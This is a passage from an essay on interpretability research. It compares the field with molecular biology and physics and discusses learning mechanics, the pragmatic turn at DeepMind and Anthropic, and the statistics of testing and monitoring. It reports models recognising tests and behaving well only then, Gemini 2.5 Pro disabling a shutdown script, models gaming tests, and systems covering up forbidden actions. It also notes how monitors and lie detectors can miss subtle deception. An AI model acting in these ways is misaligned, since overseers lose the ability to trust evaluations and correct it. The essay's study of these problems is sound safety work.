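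Kwa proposed that the most useful kind of work depends on a field's age. Researchers can work on instruments, experiments or "deconfusion", which means getting basic concepts clear, and each becomes less useful the more of it people have already done. In his view, a lack of theory limited both physics and biology early on, but they are now mature enough that experiment and engineering are the main limits. He was unsure what this implies for AI. Nobody has a clear account of what it is to be an agent, which suggests an early stage. But engineers have built impressive systems with little help from theory, and nobody knows whether intelligence is simple enough for a theory to describe.

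Molecular biology does not fit Kwa's order very well. Its most ambitious early theories, Bohr's and Schrödinger's hopes for new principles, led nowhere. A shortage of usable specimens and the mistaken belief that genes were protein held the field back. Two of the theories that predicted most, Watson and Crick's copying scheme and Crick's adaptors, came in 1953 and 1955, once there was a structure for DNA to reason from. Luria and Delbrück's statistics came earlier, in 1943, but they were a way to interpret one kind of experiment. If this pattern is general, theorists of neural networks should do best after somebody has found a reliable description of what is inside one, and the trouble with sparse autoencoders suggests that nobody has yet.

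### Networks as organisms

Much interpretability research takes its approach from biology. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, collected comparisons between the two subjects in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021). He thought analogies with physics encourage researchers to take a broad view, while analogies with biology encourage them to look closely at internal structure. He compared people who study the insides of neural networks to early anatomists, who dissected unfamiliar animals and described what they found before they had any organising principles.

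Olah was sceptical that artificial networks have much in common with brains, but changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things that neuroscientists had already found. For example, some neurons in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, respond to a particular person whether the input is a photograph, a drawing or the person's written name. Neuroscientists had reported similar neurons in human patients.

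Neural networks can also be compared to networks of genes that regulate each other, which biologists simplify by looking for small, recurring patterns of connection. In a "toggle switch", two genes each turn the other off, so the one that becomes more active stays on. Olah saw the same pattern in a network that recognises dogs, where detectors for heads facing left and heads facing right suppress each other over successive layers. Another recurring pattern appears in the early layers of vision networks, where many detectors are rotated copies of one another. Describing these copies as a family can make a circuit up to 50 times simpler.

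Olah warned that the analogies were speculative and that he might not stand by them on further thought. He also noted that biologists' methods for finding such patterns rely on most genes not interacting, but in a neural network nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so researchers cannot simply borrow the methods. The analogies give researchers things to look for, as Schrödinger's comparison of the gene with a written code did, but they do not show that a biological approach will succeed.

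### The search for simple laws

*Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay from 2025, argues that the biological approach adds complexity to systems that already have too much. To explain a language model, researchers attach more networks to it. These produce millions of features, which can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. Physicists had more success with gases by ignoring the individual molecules. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few quantities such as pressure and temperature are enough to describe it for most purposes. The essay proposes looking for similar quantities in language models, and ideally for something like a second law of thermodynamics.

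Physicists have simplified living things in this way too. They found that four numbers account for about 95 per cent of the variation in a roundworm's shape as it crawls, a compact description of behaviour that researchers had not obtained from the wiring diagram. The essay suggests that neural networks might also be simple in some respects, citing findings that many different networks follow similar paths during training and end up with similar internal representations.

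One reader commented that the contrast with biology was too simple, because physics also includes sudden changes, such as freezing, and some neuroscientists already use statistical physics. The reader worried mainly about safety. A single rhyming sentence can sometimes get a model to ignore its safety training, and an average over millions of numbers will not reveal this. For example, if one dangerous prompt shifts a quantity by 100 units, the average over a million prompts moves by only 0.0001 units. The reader added that a quantity is useful for safety only if engineers can control it predictably and with few resources.

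The essay's author replied that a general law could still guide research by ruling things out, as the second law of thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines. Such a law would help with safety if it ruled out some dangerous behaviour, but the essay does not propose one.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make a more detailed case. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". It would describe how a network's weights move during training, as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. They describe the obstacle to such a theory as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They think the theory is possible partly because researchers know the network's design, the data, the goal and the rule for adjusting the weights, and can record every step of training.

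Some small pieces of the theory already work. At each step of training, a program computes the gradient g, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It averages this over a batch of examples and moves the weights θ a short way in the direction that reduces the error:

θ(new) = θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Engineers found that if they double both the learning rate and the batch size, and take half as many steps, training goes almost exactly as before. This follows from the equation. Two ordinary steps with gradients g₁ and g₂ move the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂). One step on both batches combined has an average gradient of (g₁ + g₂)/2, so at twice the learning rate it moves the weights by the same amount. This holds as long as the first step's change to the weights barely alters the second gradient.

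Another result saves a lot of money. The best learning rate usually gets smaller as a network gets wider, and nobody can afford to train a very large model dozens of times to find it. Theorists asked how the learning rate and other settings would have to change with width for an infinitely wide network to keep learning new features. The answer takes the form

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

where the theory supplies the exponent c for each part of the network. If c is −1, a layer 32 times as wide needs a learning rate 32 times smaller. Engineers find η₀ by experimenting on a small model and then use it for the large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is strictly about infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well on real models.

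These results come from a theory of the subject, but they predict how well training will go, not what the network has learned. The theory also has large gaps. The average error of language models falls as a power of their size. If the exponent were 0.1, for example, a model ten times larger would have an error about 21 per cent lower. Simon and colleagues say that a good theory should predict such exponents in advance, but researchers still have to measure them.

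They do not want learning mechanics to replace interpretability. They call their own subject the physics of deep learning, interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals its psychology. A mathematical theory of training would be too low-level to explain meanings, since nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. But it could test the assumptions behind interpretability tools, such as that features are directions in activation space and that few are active at once. It might also explain why particular circuits form during training. Interpretability researchers, in turn, give theorists findings to explain.

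A theory of training would resemble Pauling's contribution more than Schrödinger's. Pauling used the rules of chemical bonding to work out which protein helices were possible. Researchers could similarly use a theory of training to predict which features a network is likely to form, and so reject some of the false ones an autoencoder finds. They cannot do this yet, and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature among their open problems.

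### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed

The largest AI companies have not waited for such a theory. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and would judge its progress by measurable results on "proxy tasks", which use today's models to stand in for a longer-term goal. One such task is finding a hidden aim that other researchers have trained into a model.

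One reason was disappointment. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured how accurately they reconstructed activations, but it never worked out how much a given improvement in accuracy mattered. The remaining errors showed no sign of going away. Interventions are also hard to interpret because networks compensate for damage, and newer models are harder to trace because they act over many steps and use outside tools. At the same time, models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as resisting shutdown or gaming their tests.

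The team's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers calculated a direction from the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, then steered the model by subtracting that direction while it worked.

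With this direction weakened, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), one of the leaders of the DeepMind team, concluded that simple steering had worked better than complicated methods. Steering did not require a full account of how the model recognised tests. But the 8 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the subtraction removed only test recognition and did not cause misbehaviour in some other way. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. A negative control would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same length and see whether the rate also rises.

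Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. For example, the researchers investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

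Critics of this approach reply that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It wants results within about ten years, and aims to check after two weeks whether a new line of exploration is productive.

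Perutz would have failed both tests. He took up haemoglobin in 1937 and had no way to find the phases until 1953. But he is famous because he succeeded, and historians write less about people who spent fifteen years on photographs they never learned to interpret. He also had a clear measure of success, since a correct structure would have to reproduce the brightness of thousands of spots, and people trying to reverse-engineer a language model have no measure as strict.

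Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work by breaking them down into parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and is also looking for ways to describe a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

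One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may soon learn less by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. Developers will therefore need to monitor activations directly. He also points to incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led the model to act as it did, and its written account may be incomplete.

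Some researchers still hope for a full explanation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in 2026 that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most people had assumed. In one test, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's error by only 2.9 per cent. Goodfire also found that most neurons had a single identifiable role. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

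If Goodfire is right, the theory that networks store features as overlapping directions may have led people to build complicated tools where simple ones would have worked. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used. Researchers want to use interpretability to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the explanations should also work on nonsense, on attempts to get round safety training, and on patterns the model has never seen. They should also predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by reading the prompt.

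### Where the comparison breaks down

Biologists in the 1930s could not see the molecules they were arguing about, and much of the work described in earlier sections went into getting any usable signal from them. Interpretability researchers can read a model's activations exactly, change any one of them, and run the model again. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and produces 2,304 numbers per layer for each token, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields about 60 million activations. This access weakens the argument that interpretability needs its own version of X-ray crystallography to see inside models. Researchers still lack a way to turn the numbers into an explanation. A better calculation could provide one, and it would count as a tool, but choosing it requires assumptions about how networks store information, so on balance the easy access to activations strengthens the case for theory.

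Researchers can also watch a network form. Nobody can replay the evolution of haemoglobin, but a laboratory can train the same small network a hundred times, changing the data slightly and recording every step. Theorists can therefore test a prediction about learning in days, whereas nobody could test the comma-free code until biochemists had learned to make artificial RNA.

Companies replace their language models within months, and an autoencoder or a verbalizer trained on one model will not usually work on the next. Perutz did not have this problem, because haemoglobin stayed the same throughout his work and none of his measurements went out of date. The rapid replacement of models counts against catalogues of a single model's features that take a lot of work to build. It favours tools that are quick to make, such as a direction calculated from two prompts, and theories that apply to every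 model.

A catalogue would keep more of its value if different networks learned the same features, and there is some evidence that they do. Simon and colleagues report that image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point, and that the internal representations of language models grow more like those of vision models as the language models improve. But they also cite recent work showing that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how one measures it. Theory also has a timing problem, since Simon and colleagues hope to see their open problems solved within a decade, while Lindsey's team is planning for the next 18 months.

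A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas a protein scatters X-rays the same way whether or not someone is testing it. This undermines any conclusion that rests on behaviour alone and strengthens the case for tools that read activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 per cent would have been very misleading without such a tool. Using their natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. But such tools may detect only the obvious cases. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works when a model explicitly plans to lie but fails when the deception is more subtle. Researchers need some theory of how a model represents deception to tell how much a detector misses.

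Safety also requires a kind of knowledge that molecular biologists seldom needed. Meselson and Stahl measured billions of DNA molecules at once, and a few odd ones would not have mattered. With an AI system that serves millions of people, the few odd cases may be the dangerous ones. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n random test conversations all look fine is

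(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If the failure rate p is one in a million, 10,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. To be 95 per cent confident that p is no higher than one in a million, a company would need about three million tests without a failure. Even that number assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot distinguish between them.

In principle this favours theory, because only a general argument can cover situations that nobody has tested. But learning mechanics does not aim to provide such an argument. Simon and colleagues explicitly prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. A full mechanical explanation of a model might provide such guarantees, but Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with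 him.

Monitoring avoids part of the problem, because a monitor checks each conversation as it happens and does not have to predict which ones will go wrong. It still has to be extremely accurate. Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful conversations but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and probably the harmful one. A company could have people or a slower program check those flagged conversations, so a tool like this can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the model. However, researchers measure its error rates on examples they already have, and the rates may be much worse for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.
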